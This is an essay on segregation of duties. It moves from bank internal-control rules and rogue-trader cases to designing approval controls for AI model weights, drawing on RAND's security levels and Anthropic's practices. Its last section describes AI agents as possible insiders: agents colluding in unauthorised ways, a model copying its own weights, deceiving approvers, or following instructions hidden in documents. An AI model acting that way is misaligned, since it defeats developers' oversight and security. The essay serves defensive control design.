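The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and regulators whose standards bind a bank only where a national authority adopts them. Its early guidance on controls dealt with particular activities, such as derivatives, but its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) covers all of a bank's activities. According to the committee's press release, the framework's thirteen principles range from the duties of managers to the correction of faults.

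Principle 6, which the Reserve Bank of India reproduces, calls for appropriate segregation of duties and says staff should not have conflicting responsibilities. A bank should look for potential conflicts, reduce them and have someone independent monitor the rest. The principle also applies outside the trading room, for example to an employee who approves and makes the same payment.

The Committee leaves each bank to decide which duties conflict. Some national rules are more specific. Under *Segregation of Functions* (2019), issued by the Saudi central bank (SAMA), no single person at a foreign bank's branch may have unrestricted authority to initiate transactions, bind the branch, make payments and also account for them.

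Read literally, the Saudi rule lets one person hold any three of those four powers. Someone who could initiate a trade, bind the bank and keep the records would need a colleague only to make the payments. Leeson was in roughly that position when he asked London for margin. Principle 6 is vaguer, but it is stricter because two duties are enough to create a conflict.

The Basel Committee also publishes principles on operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The principles, last revised in 2021, include a warning that conflicting duties can allow an individual, or a team without dual controls (such as two-person approval) or other countermeasures, to hide losses. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2012) has copied this warning into its rulebook. At National Australia Bank, the four traders who hid their losses together all worked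 on one desk, so a rule that covered only individuals would not have addressed the danger.

A 2014 Basel Committee review found that many large banks had not yet fully implemented the operational-risk principles, and that the three lines of defence were among the weak points.

### Two weeks away from the desk

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) is based on the observation that most embezzlements require the offender to be constantly present. Under the guidance, a bank should first identify its sensitive jobs, concentrating on people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or alter its books. It should then keep the people in those jobs away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year.

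Suppose Weber, the imaginary futures trader, hides a position behind a fictitious trade. The trade would come up for confirmation on the fifth day, so he replaces it every fourth day. If he goes on leave, nobody replaces the trade, and a colleague receives the query within a week.

This works only under certain conditions, which the Federal Reserve sets out:

- The bank blocks the absent employee's remote access. Otherwise Weber can cancel the trade from his hotel.
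- Nobody carries out his instructions while he is away.
- Another employee does his daily work. If the work simply waits for him, so do the queries.
- The absence is long enough for all pending transactions to clear.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Société Générale reconciled its positions with ClickOptions once a month, and a two-week absence starting on a random day has about a 46 per cent chance of including a monthly check. A trader who chooses his own dates can avoid the check. Klein, at Macquarie, kept postponing the clearing dates of his fictitious trades, and he could have set them far enough ahead to cover a holiday. Two weeks is a sensible minimum for a bank that checks trades daily, but it may be too short for one that relies on month-end controls.

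Mandatory leave also does little against a theft that takes a single step. The thieves who sent false payment instructions from Bangladesh Bank did not have to maintain false records for months afterwards.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, goes further than the Federal Reserve. Its manual, quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?*, recommends two weeks' uninterrupted absence for officers and employees generally. Neither text is law. BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?* reports that the Federal Reserve, when asked, said no statute or Federal Reserve regulation required the leave.

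A bank may also grant exceptions, as long as it documents them and tells its internal auditors. Small banks can rotate people between jobs if compulsory leave would be too great a burden. The Federal Reserve reissued the guidance in October 2025, changing it only to remove references to reputational risk.

### What supervisors added after Société Générale

Kerviel had been reluctant to take holidays, and the FSA addressed leave in issue 25 of its newsletter, *Market Watch*, in March 2008. By then, its staff had spoken informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. The newsletter set out 17 questions and recommendations.

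The FSA used mild language, saying that banks should "consider" the measures and encourage traders to take two weeks' leave. A follow-up, issue 29, appeared on 30 October 2008, according to Katten's *London Update* (2008). The trade publication Risk reported in *FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls* that banks had found gaps in their own arrangements for compulsory leave, access to computer systems and cancelled trades. Twelve years after the Federal Reserve's letter, some of the largest trading banks in London were still not reliably ensuring that their traders took leave.

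The advice in the two newsletters closely matches what had gone wrong in earlier cases. In this table, the items from issue 25 come from an unsigned blog post, *Rogue Trader Risk* (2008), and those from issue 29 come from Risk.

| Advice | Issue | Case in which it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Add up minor warnings about one trader from different departments | 25 | Société Générale, where nobody combined the alerts about Kerviel |
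| Have outside parties send confirmations and valuations directly to the middle or back office | 25 | Daiwa, where Iguchi forged the custodian's statements |
| Report traders who cancel or amend many orders to senior managers | 25 | Société Générale, which had no control on cancelled trades |
| Investigate large differences between changes in the value of positions and margin calls | 29 | Barings, where the margin requests did not fit a matched position |
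| Replace month-end controls with daily ones | 29 | Société Générale, where most of the false provisions had gone by the end of the month |
| Consider regular tests for fraud | 29 | Possibly all of them |

UBS drew on issue 25's good advice in its 2008 review, but its controls still did not prevent a $2.3 billion loss three years later.

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) produced its *Guidelines on the management of operational risk in market-related activities* in October 2010. The guidelines contain 17 principles on governance, internal controls and reporting. Under them, banks should set and enforce limits on the value that each trader can buy and sell, record conversations about transactions and have warning systems for breaches, according to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010). One principle deals with the nominal value of trades. This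 addressed a weakness at Société Générale, which had limited only Kerviel's net position, a measure that failed to reveal €30 billion of futures.

CEBS's *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) records how the supervisors responded when banks and their trade associations objected to parts of the draft. Several respondents thought the text too prescriptive. One objected that a bank could not "guarantee" segregation of duties, so CEBS changed the verb to "provide for". Another proposed giving risk managers on committees the power to reverse trades, but CEBS declined to require it.

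CEBS also changed its rule on leave, because two compulsory weeks might conflict with national labour law. It accepted a "desk holiday" as an alternative, in which the employee keeps working without access to front-office systems. This satisfies the Federal Reserve's condition about access but makes the condition about instructions much harder to enforce, since a trader on a desk holiday may be sitting across the room from the colleague who has taken over his positions.

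National supervisors had to apply the guidelines or explain why they did not. The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced CEBS in 2011 and has since confirmed that CEBS guidelines still apply unless expressly repealed. In 2023 someone asked whether this included the 2010 guidelines on trading. The EBA rejected the question in April 2024 because its earlier answer had already dealt with the matter.

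EU law already requires banks to have sound arrangements for managing operational risk, and the EBA's *Consultation Paper on Operational Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes binding technical standards that would specify what this means. The EBA published the draft in August 2026, and it is not yet in force.

### Making a named manager responsible

At Barings, managers in Singapore, London and Tokyo each believed someone else was supervising Leeson. The UK now tries to prevent this through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must show the regulators how these fit together.

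If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that part of the business, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that job could reasonably be expected to take. Ministers dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove they had acted reasonably.

Regulators have seldom used these powers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620 over a failed computer migration. The regime was already in force when Klein entered his first fictitious trade at Macquarie's London branch. One fraud is weak evidence about whether the regime deters misconduct, but it shows that naming a responsible manager does not by itself fix a gap in reconciliation.

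These are the main texts and their standing in October 2026:

| Text | What a bank should do | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve letter, 1996 | Keep staff in sensitive posts away for at least two weeks | Guidance, reissued in October 2025 |
| Basel internal-control framework, 1998 | Give nobody conflicting duties | Listed as current, and cited in the Basel Committee's *Principle 26* (2024) on how supervisors judge internal controls |
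| *Market Watch* 25 and 29, 2008 | Consider the measures described above | Advice from a regulator that no longer exists, though its successor, the FCA, still enforces the general duty to have adequate controls |
| CEBS guidelines, 2010 | Follow 17 principles on trading | Listed by the EBA as final, with binding standards proposed |
| Basel operational-risk principles, revised 2021 | Avoid conflicting duties in teams as well as individuals | Current international standard |
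| UK senior managers regime, 2016 | Give named managers responsibility for each area | Law |

### Why loss data cannot settle the question

Nobody has measured how much fraud segregation of duties prevents, and data on losses are poorly suited to measuring it because very large losses are too rare. Four of the banks described so far (Barings, Daiwa, Société Générale and UBS) each lost more than a billion dollars, and the losses came to light over 17 years, from 1995 to 2011.

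Suppose four such losses in 17 years is the normal rate and a new rule halves it. If the losses are independent of each other, they follow a Poisson distribution, and there is still a 14 per cent chance of four or more in the next 17 years. If the rule does nothing, there is a 24 per cent chance of two or fewer. A regulator would have to wait many decades to tell whether the rule had halved the risk or had no effect.

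Smaller losses are more common, and banks pool records of them in databases that use the Basel Committee's categories. These categories include unauthorised trading under internal fraud, but only when it causes a monetary loss. If Kerviel had stopped at the end of 2007, his positions of €30 billion would have left the bank with a gain of about €1.5 billion, and a loss database might have contained no record of them.

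Fraud counts have a different fault in that better checks can increase them. For example, a group of banks might have 100 hidden frauds, of which weak controls reveal 30. If separating duties prevents half of the frauds and independent clerks discover 40 of the remaining 50, recorded fraud rises by a third even though actual fraud has halved.

Reported fraud totals can change greatly for reasons unrelated to dishonesty, as they did in India. In its annual report for 2024–25, the central bank said that banks had reported 23,953 frauds, about a third fewer than the year before, while the amount involved had nearly tripled to ₹36,014 crore. More than half of that amount came from 122 old cases that banks had withdrawn after a Supreme Court judgment about how to classify frauds, and then reported again.

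The same report sorts frauds by type of business, such as loans or cards, and not by whether employees took part. It therefore can't be used to check the guess by senior Indian bankers that about one per cent of recruits are insider fraudsters.

### What the fraud examiners' surveys add

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated at all kinds of organisation. These surveys are probably the most widely quoted evidence on controls.

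In the survey's 2022 edition, the median loss at organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation was roughly half that at organisations without. This is consistent with leave exposing fraud, but some of the difference may be due to other controls, because the survey compared controls one at a time. A bank that makes its staff take leave probably also has internal auditors, a whistleblowing hotline and software that monitors transactions, and the survey found lower losses with several of these as well.

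In the same edition, the median loss was $57,000 when one person acted alone and $219,000 when three or more colluded. Conspirators may steal more because they can get round more checks, or large frauds may need more people. These explanations have different implications for separation of duties, and the survey data are not enough to distinguish them.

Tips are the most common way these frauds are detected, accounting for 43 per cent of the 1,921 cases in the 2024 edition, about three times as many as internal audit. This gives some indirect support to separation, because splitting a task means that more people see part of it and can report what looks wrong. Junior employees exposed the traders at National Australia Bank in this way.

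Segregation of duties is not among the controls that the surveys compare. It would be difficult to include, because almost any organisation would claim to have it. A survey question about whether duties were separate would not have distinguished Daiwa, Société Générale and UBS from a bank where the separation was real.

Banks also tend to change many controls at once, so if fraud later falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible. After a scandal, for example, a bank that follows the FSA's advice will review its leave policy, passwords, reconciliations and reports on cancelled trades within a few months.

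The case for separation therefore rests mainly on investigators' findings about particular methods. The Barings inquiry is strong evidence that separation prevents the method Leeson used, but it does not show how many people would have tried another method instead, as Kerviel and Adoboli did at banks where Leeson's was unavailable.

A bank could learn more about its own controls by testing them, as the FSA suggested in 2008. If it enters 30 realistic false trades and control staff question every one, it can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten trades of that kind. It could run the test before and after separating two duties, changing nothing else. The test would measure detection but not deterrence, and the result would hold only for the tricks the testers thought of.

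### Rule-breaking that makes money

All of this assumes that banks want to stop unauthorised trading, which Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, questioned in *Accounting for Greed* (2000). She argued that firms have reasons to tolerate traders who break the rules profitably. Strict controls cost money and may discourage profitable, aggressive trading, and the managers who are supposed to enforce limits often share in the profits when traders break them.

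Suppose, for example, that ignoring a desk's limits earns a bank an extra $10 million a year but creates a 1-in-200 chance each year of losing $2.3 billion. The expected loss is $11.5 million a year, so the bank should enforce the limits. But the desk's manager has a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without such a loss and collecting a bonus every year. If the loss came, he might lose his job, but he would not have to repay the $2.3 billion.

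The evidence supports a limited version of Krawiec's argument. A manager at UBS congratulated Adoboli on the profit from a position far over his limit, and Kerviel's desk at Société Générale often exceeded its limit without serious consequences. The FSA concluded that UBS had not actively discouraged or penalised risk-taking, because nobody on the desk was disciplined for the breaches. But there is no good evidence that either bank knowingly accepted positions large enough to threaten it. Tolerating small breaches seems instead to have made the large ones harder to notice, which may be almost as damaging as knowingly accepting them.

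In *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), Krawiec also criticised rules under which banks assess their own operational risk and hold capital against it. Krawiec argued that the banks with the worst controls are the least likely to assess themselves accurately, and that their assessments may give everyone else a false sense of security. UBS reviewed its own exposure to rogue traders two years after Adoboli began hiding trades and reached a reassuring conclusion, which fits this criticism well.

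Supervisors have responded mainly by making weak controls expensive. The FSA set its fine for UBS at 15 per cent of the trading division's revenue, or £42.4 million, which it considered a sufficient deterrent, then reduced it by 30 per cent because the bank settled early. The fine UBS paid was only about 2 per cent of its loss on the trades, so it probably added little to the bank's own reasons to prevent a repeat.

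UBS also took back bonuses and withheld half of the deferred pay of the people involved, which came to more than £34 million. This was more than the fine, and it fell on individuals whose incentives Krawiec had criticised. The UK's senior managers regime targets the same people. A manager who can lose pay and a career over breaches he ignored will find the calculation above less attractive.

Penalties of this kind can backfire. Respondents to the CEBS consultation warned that linking pay to operational risk could discourage employees from reporting problems. CEBS replied that banks could take this into account or offset it with other controls. The objection deserves a better answer, because detective controls depend on people's willingness to report awkward discrepancies. A bank could reduce the problem by penalising managers for failing to act on reports rather than for the number they receive.

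### What separation costs

Separating duties requires more people, which is hardest to justify in a small office. Barings' auditors asked for an experienced person to run the Singapore back office, but senior managers refused because there was not enough work. At an assumed salary of £100,000 a year, the hire would have been worthwhile if it reduced the annual chance of a loss the size of Barings' eventual £927 million by just over one in 10,000. Managers who compare the salary only with the amount of settlement work will undervalue the position, because most of its benefit comes from preventing a rare loss.

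But few offices can lose £927 million. In an office that could lose at most £1 million, the same salary would pay for itself only if it cut the annual risk of that loss by at least ten percentage points. Such an office would usually do better with a cheaper substitute, such as job rotation or frequent review by an outside manager.

Compulsory leave costs a bank less than it seems to, because most employees would have taken the holiday anyway. If 1,000 employees each spend two weeks away, the bank has to cover 2,000 weeks of work, equivalent to more than 40 full-time jobs, but it would need most of that cover without the rule. The extra expense comes from training colleagues to do unfamiliar work well enough to recognise when something is wrong.

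Approvals cause delay as well as expense. An approver who spends three minutes on each of 200 requests a day needs ten hours, so the bank must either hire a second approver or accept quicker, less careful checks. Urgent requests wait if no approver is available. A bank can shorten the wait by authorising more approvers, but each one gives a dishonest requester another possible accomplice.

Suppose each approver is available 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and has the 0.001 annual probability of being willing to steal used earlier:

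| Number of approvers | Chance that at least one is available | Chance that at least one is willing to steal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 96% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 0.5% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 4.9% |

Five approvers provide nearly the same availability as 50, with about a tenth of the risk. But people go home at the same time and take the same public holidays, so a bank would need to spread its approvers across shifts to get these results.

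Separation can also make control staff worse at their jobs. Respondents to CEBS argued that placing control staff alongside each business unit helps them understand what they are checking. CEBS allowed this, but warned that dividing control functions too finely had contributed to earlier rogue-trading losses. It said banks had to prevent gaps between those functions. Working alongside a business unit does not guarantee that control staff understand it, as the UBS case shows.

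## Splitting the authority to move model weights

Banks separated duties using paper records long before software could enforce the separation. In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned the practice into rules that a computer could enforce. They argued that military systems concentrated on who could read secrets, while businesses mainly needed to control who could change records. Computing societies and US government bodies sponsored a workshop that October in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

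### From the ledger to the file

In the Clark–Wilson model, employees can change important data only by running approved programs. Each permission specifies a person, a program and the data it may change. Weber, the imaginary futures trader, might have permission to run the trade-entry program on the bank's ledger, while a clerk has permission to run the reconciliation program. Someone must certify that the full list of permissions keeps conflicting duties apart, and whoever certifies a program may not also use it. Every program adds an entry to a log that nobody can rewrite.

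The security model needs adapting before it can protect weights, because it was designed to stop improper changes and copying a file does not change the original. A developer can make the weights readable only through an approved copying program and treat its inventory of authorised copies as the ledger. Each new copy then changes a protected record, so the security model's rules apply to copying.

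Software can separate duties by role, so that the people who approve transfers can never request one. It can instead separate them by request, so that anyone in the group may request or approve transfers, but nobody may approve their own request. Computer scientists call these static and dynamic separation of duty.

The dynamic version is harder to enforce because the system has to track who has already acted on each request, which a fixed list of permissions does not record. Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from real commerce that could not be implemented using only the US government's criteria for trusted computers, although a business could implement it efficiently. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which had a sensible policy that included separation of duty but did not satisfy the Clark–Wilson rules. The rules are a useful guide,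 but a system can break them and still separate duties properly.

The right version for a developer depends partly on how many people it can spare. Suppose six employees handle transfers and each is available 80 per cent of the time. Each transfer needs one person to request it, another to approve it and a third to carry it out. If each step has its own fixed pair of employees, all three steps are covered 88 per cent of the time. If any of the six may take any step, but only one per transfer, the figure rises to 98 per cent. However, this also gives conspirators more possible partners. In the earlier example of 100 bank employees, letting everyone both request and approve roughly doubled the risk of collusion.

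### Why weights move

Weights move for several ordinary reasons:

- During training, software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the unfinished weights, so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work.
- Evaluators test the model. Most only need to send it questions, but researchers who retrain it or study its internal workings may need the weights themselves.
- The systems that answer customers load the weights onto many machines, and onto more when demand rises.
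- A cloud partner that sells access to the model may hold a copy in its own data centres.

Software makes most of these copies automatically. A training run that saves a checkpoint every hour for 90 days produces 2,160 of them, and no approver would read that many requests carefully. It makes more sense for two people to approve the program that saves the checkpoints and the places where it may put them. Weber's bank did much the same when it gave him written limits and let him trade within them.

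Many later recommendations originate in a report on securing model weights by the research institute RAND (2024). RAND says several people should approve each full copy of the weights sent somewhere new. Its examples are setting up a new data centre and duplicating a model already in production.

Copies that leave the developer's own systems are the hardest to control. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had approved copies for outside researchers who requested them, but it could not control what they did with those copies.

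### Five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. The first level consists of basic precautions such as antivirus software and staff training. The others go further in controlling who can copy weights:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rules that affect copying |
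|---|---|---|
| 2 | Opportunists, but not dishonest employees | Weights stay on servers, and nobody can edit the record of who used them |
| 3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and only 20 people can make copies |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits the flow of data out, and changes to the code that controls access wait at least 24 hours for review |
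| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights outside production sit on a network with no outside connection, and everyone's access is supervised |

Segregation of duties matters most from level 3, the first to treat employees as a threat. But level 3 relies less on extra signatures than on reducing the number of people who can read the whole file. RAND suggests three ways for researchers to work with weights they cannot copy:

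- They can use a few functions that the security team has checked, which return the model's answers or the results of a training step. The check has to be thorough, because a function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless until someone calls it 500 billion times.
- They can run any code they like in an environment with an egress limit, which lets out too little data for a useful copy.
- They can work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

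Under these rules, up to 100 people could use the egress-limited environment and up to 50 the isolated one. Nobody has measured whether these are the right numbers. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Sella Nevo, who led the study, took the stricter view in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He calculated that even if a chief executive were 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees, the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds.

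RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. The experts broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Stated practice and outside checks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its use of two-person approval, and recommended the method to the industry in *Frontier model security* in July 2023. Under this design, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a colleague to approve it for a limited period and gives a business reason. Anthropic said large technology firms already used the method widely and that even young AI companies could adopt it.

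Anthropic had automated this for model weights by May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key, writes a justification and obtains a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company introduced the system with more than 100 other new controls, including preliminary limits on outbound data, as part of a security standard for its more capable models.

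As Anthropic describes it, the second person authorises access for a period. RAND's level 3 is stricter because the approvers must agree to a particular copy and a fixed number of copies. A bank that approved a clerk's access to the payments system for an hour, without seeing his payments, would be much less protected than one that approved each payment.

The 2025 standard also excluded the insiders who most resemble rogue traders. It required protection against "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as employees without access to systems that process weights. Employees who had such access, or could request it, were "sophisticated" insiders and out of scope. This group included everyone entitled to use the two-person system. The system may still stop some of them, but Anthropic mainly claimed that it made the weights less likely to be exposed if a single account was compromised.

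Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as extending security to insiders. In his reading, its recommendation for the whole industry covers even chief executives and refers to RAND's level 4. He objects that Anthropic still decides for itself whether its safety arguments are good enough. Anthropic's separate roadmap lists preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models as a goal.

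Outsiders have verified much less than Anthropic has stated. The company reported that third parties had audited the initial design of its 2025 controls and suggested important improvements, and that it held several security certificates. Such certificates cover a company's security management in general and do not establish whether one engineer could copy a model alone. Somebody would have to test that by trying it. Anthropic also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls". A control can look complete to its owner and still miss the trades that matter, as happened at UBS.

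Outsiders also cannot confirm how well cloud partners control access to the weights. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and argues that its protections do not cover staff at the cloud companies that hold its weights. Anthropic requires these partners to apply equivalent controls, including approval of access. If they do, the objection is much weaker, but only an inspection of the partners' own access lists would show whether they do.

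In April 2026 a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, and used them for unassigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider alerted Anthropic, which then contained it within 90 minutes. The company says nobody took any weights. The control over who could use the models failed, but the separation between using a model and copying it seems to have held.

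*Closing the AI Security Gap*, published after the incident, proposes that leading developers jointly commit in their safety policies to stronger security for their internal models. A joint commitment would answer one commercial objection to strict controls, that a developer adopting them alone may fall behind its rivals. The evidence here about Anthropic doesn't show whether controls at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or other developers are stronger or weaker.

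### One transfer through five hands

Suppose Lind, an engineer at an AI developer, needs to put a one-terabyte model in a cloud partner's new data centre. A design that combines RAND's recommendations with the lessons of the bank cases would divide the work among a requester, an approver, an executor, a log keeper and a reviewer.

Lind is the requester. She logs in with a security key and enters the model, the destination, the number of copies and the reason. She has no permission to read the files. She must pick the destination from a list that another team maintains, so that she can't enter a placeholder, as Kerviel could at Société Générale by writing "pending" instead of the other party's name. Every destination on the list must also enforce the same copying rules. Otherwise Lind could request an innocent-looking copy to a server she administers and send it on without asking anyone.

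She cannot edit the request after submitting it. Changing the destination or date requires a new request and a new approval. At Macquarie, Klein kept his false trades on the books by editing their dates.

Lind can cancel her request, but the system keeps a record of it, along with her reason and any questions the approver asked. Kerviel relied on cancelling fake trades before anyone could confirm them. Someone who cancels a request to move weights whenever an approver starts asking questions may be looking for a less careful approver.

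The approver should not work for Lind or for Lind's manager. At National Australia Bank, the head of the desk was one of the four traders who hid the losses. The system therefore picks the approver at random from a small pool of people outside Lind's department, and an executive such as the chief information security officer must also agree.

The approver first checks that the partner really expects the model by phoning a contact whose number is in the company's own directory. The Frankfurt manager's colleagues sometimes skipped the equivalent call to the client. In Kerviel's case, a call to Deutsche Bank exposed his forged emails.

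The approver then has to see exactly what the system will copy. Bybit's signers approved a theft because they relied on an altered page. To avoid this, the copying program calculates a fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The approver's separate device, which runs software from a different supplier, looks up the fingerprint in a catalogue and displays the model's name, the destination and the number of copies. Her digital signature covers only those details. If someone changes the destination afterwards, the signature no longer matches and the transfer fails.

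No device can show the approver whether Lind is honest, or whether somebody has misled them both. RAND warns that foreign recruiters can hide who they are and invent a cause that suits the employee. An approver who thinks AI companies should be more open, for example, might help an intelligence agency believing she was helping campaigners. When she refuses a request, the refusal should go to the security team as well as to Lind, because Lind could otherwise improve her story and ask again.

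The executor is a copying service operated by a third employee. It accepts only a current request with valid signatures from two people other than Lind, makes the approved number of copies and closes the request. The operator can start or stop the service but cannot create or sign requests. Société Générale's rule about who could enter provisions failed because the software did not enforce it. RAND recommends enforcing security rules in code wherever feasible, and warns specifically against features that force a change through or provide another way to open the files.

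An engineer who could rewrite the copying service would effectively hold all five positions, so two people must approve any change to its code. The 24-hour wait at RAND's level 4 prevents an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. An administrator who could read the disks directly would be just as dangerous, so the developer must encrypt the files with a key that only the service can use.

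The service makes a log entry before it starts copying and another when it finishes. A separate team keeps the log on its own machines, where nobody, including that team, can alter an existing entry. Leeson controlled the records of his own trades, and the thieves at Bangladesh Bank altered the local copies of their payment messages. The partner sends its receipt straight to the team that keeps the log, so nobody can forge it on the way, as Iguchi did with the custodian's statements at Daiwa.

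The next morning, the reviewer compares the approval, the log and the receipt. She works outside the research division and sees every request for every model, including those that Lind and her colleagues cancelled, amended or failed to get approved. The reports on altered trades at UBS and Macquarie reached the wrong people or left trades out.

If two records conflict, the reviewer cannot rely on Lind's explanation alone. Control staff at Société Générale and UBS repeatedly accepted the trader's explanation for a discrepancy, so she needs evidence from someone else, such as the partner. She should also hear from Lind's colleagues. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

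The reviewer is at a disadvantage compared with her counterpart in a bank, because by the morning an improper copy has already left and she can only prevent the next one. The developer therefore depends heavily on the approver and on the software that enforces her decision. It also depends on the partner, whose administrators might be able to copy the model after it arrives without any of these five people knowing.

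### When nobody can wait

The procedure will fail if people need to get round it, as the manager in Mumbai did when she shared her password to get reports in on time. An engineer whose service goes down at three in the morning, when the usual approvers are asleep, will feel similar pressure to bypass it.

In most such emergencies, the engineer only needs to reload the model onto machines that were already running it. The developer can approve that in advance, with a limit on the number of copies. For the rare remaining cases, two people on call could together open an emergency account. It would work only for destinations already on the list, expire after an hour and alert the security team immediately. Someone who wasn't involved would review its use the next day.

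The number of emergencies is worth tracking because if a team declares one every week, either its normal approvals are too slow or somebody is using the emergency process because it is easier. A similar count of altered trades, clearly presented, would have led Macquarie's supervisors to Klein.

A developer that wanted level 5, RAND's highest level of protection, would have to accept some outages. At that level, RAND puts security ahead of availability and would not let staff connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to investigate a critical fault.

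### What researchers lose

Researchers object that these controls slow their work, and this is a strong objection when it comes to everyday use of the weights. If 200 researchers each load a model once a day and wait half an hour for approval, the company loses 100 working hours a day, equivalent to more than 12 full-time jobs. It also loses the experiments that researchers skip because of the wait. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the higher-level measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

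However, most of this work does not require anyone to hold a copy of the weights. If a restricted interface handles nine in ten loads without individual approval, the loss falls to ten hours a day. RAND argues that better interfaces can considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity. Anthropic makes a related claim about its extra reviews of changes to sensitive code, which it says help against attacks through its software suppliers "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". It published no measurements with the claim.

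The reply is weaker for researchers who study how models work internally. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and this research gives users full access to the weights, so it does not fit any of the three restricted arrangements. Until somebody builds replacements, these researchers would have to use the isolated room, which is expensive and hard to expand. Some of them work on making models safer, so a badly designed restriction could delay safety research that the developer needs.

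But the objection hardly applies to Lind's request. A new data centre takes months to build, so a day's wait for approval has little effect on when it opens. Developers can therefore be strict about new full copies while giving researchers quick access through interfaces that do not let them take the weights away. Requiring approval only for the rarer requests also gives approvers more time to check each one.

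### AI agents as requesters and approvers

Lind might not fill in the form herself. Developers increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. These agents often work under an employee's login. Suppose Lind's agent submits the request and the approver's agent reads it and clicks "approve". The system records two employees, but perhaps no human has looked at the request. Similarly, the records showed two people when the officer in Mumbai authorised his own transactions under his manager's login.

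An AI agent belongs among the possible insiders. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe a human insider as a person whose potentially harmful conduct breaks the trust an organisation has placed in them, and say the description also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". They add that several well-known examples of apparent deceit by models can be explained without a human-like intention to deceive. People designing access controls do not have to decide whether an agent has such an intention, because a copy of the weights is equally lost whether the agent that released it was scheming, mistaken or following instructions hidden in a document.

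An AI agent does not necessarily count as a second person. Two agents that run on the same model may miss the same problems, and one misleading document could deceive both. In several incidents in 2026, agents also acted together in ways their developers had not authorised, so a developer cannot assume that one agent will stop another. The agents may even run on the weights that the request covers, and a developer worried about a model copying itself cannot rely on that model to check the copying.

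A safer rule is to count only people, and to treat an agent as part of whoever directs it. If Lind's agent makes the request, Lind cannot approve it, and neither can another agent working for her. Agents should also have their own logins, with fewer rights than the employees they work for. The reviewer can then tell from the log which actions a person took, and ask that person about them.

Monitoring is also necessary, because an agent may reach sensitive systems without making a formal request. In summarizing Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Those resources were not necessarily model weights, but an approval procedure does not protect against an agent that already has the access it needs.

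McCallum, writing about technology for O'Reilly, compares AI agents with rogue traders and suggests adapting the banks' controls. For example, a company could require human approval when an agent places more than ten orders an hour. It could also periodically erase the agent's memory or replace it with a new agent, much as a bank makes a trader take leave, and have people cross-check its work.

Some of this applies poorly to model weights. A threshold of ten an hour is useless when a single copy is enough to cause the harm, so a person should approve every new transfer that an agent requests. Replacing the agent with a fresh copy of the same model is also a weak equivalent of compulsory leave, because the new copy may accept whatever the last one accepted. The colleague who covered the desk in Mumbai noticed the odd withdrawals because he was a different person. A different developer's model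 would be a closer equivalent.

Agents can still help the people who decide. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. An agent could warn Lind's approver that a destination is new or that the stated reason does not match the model.

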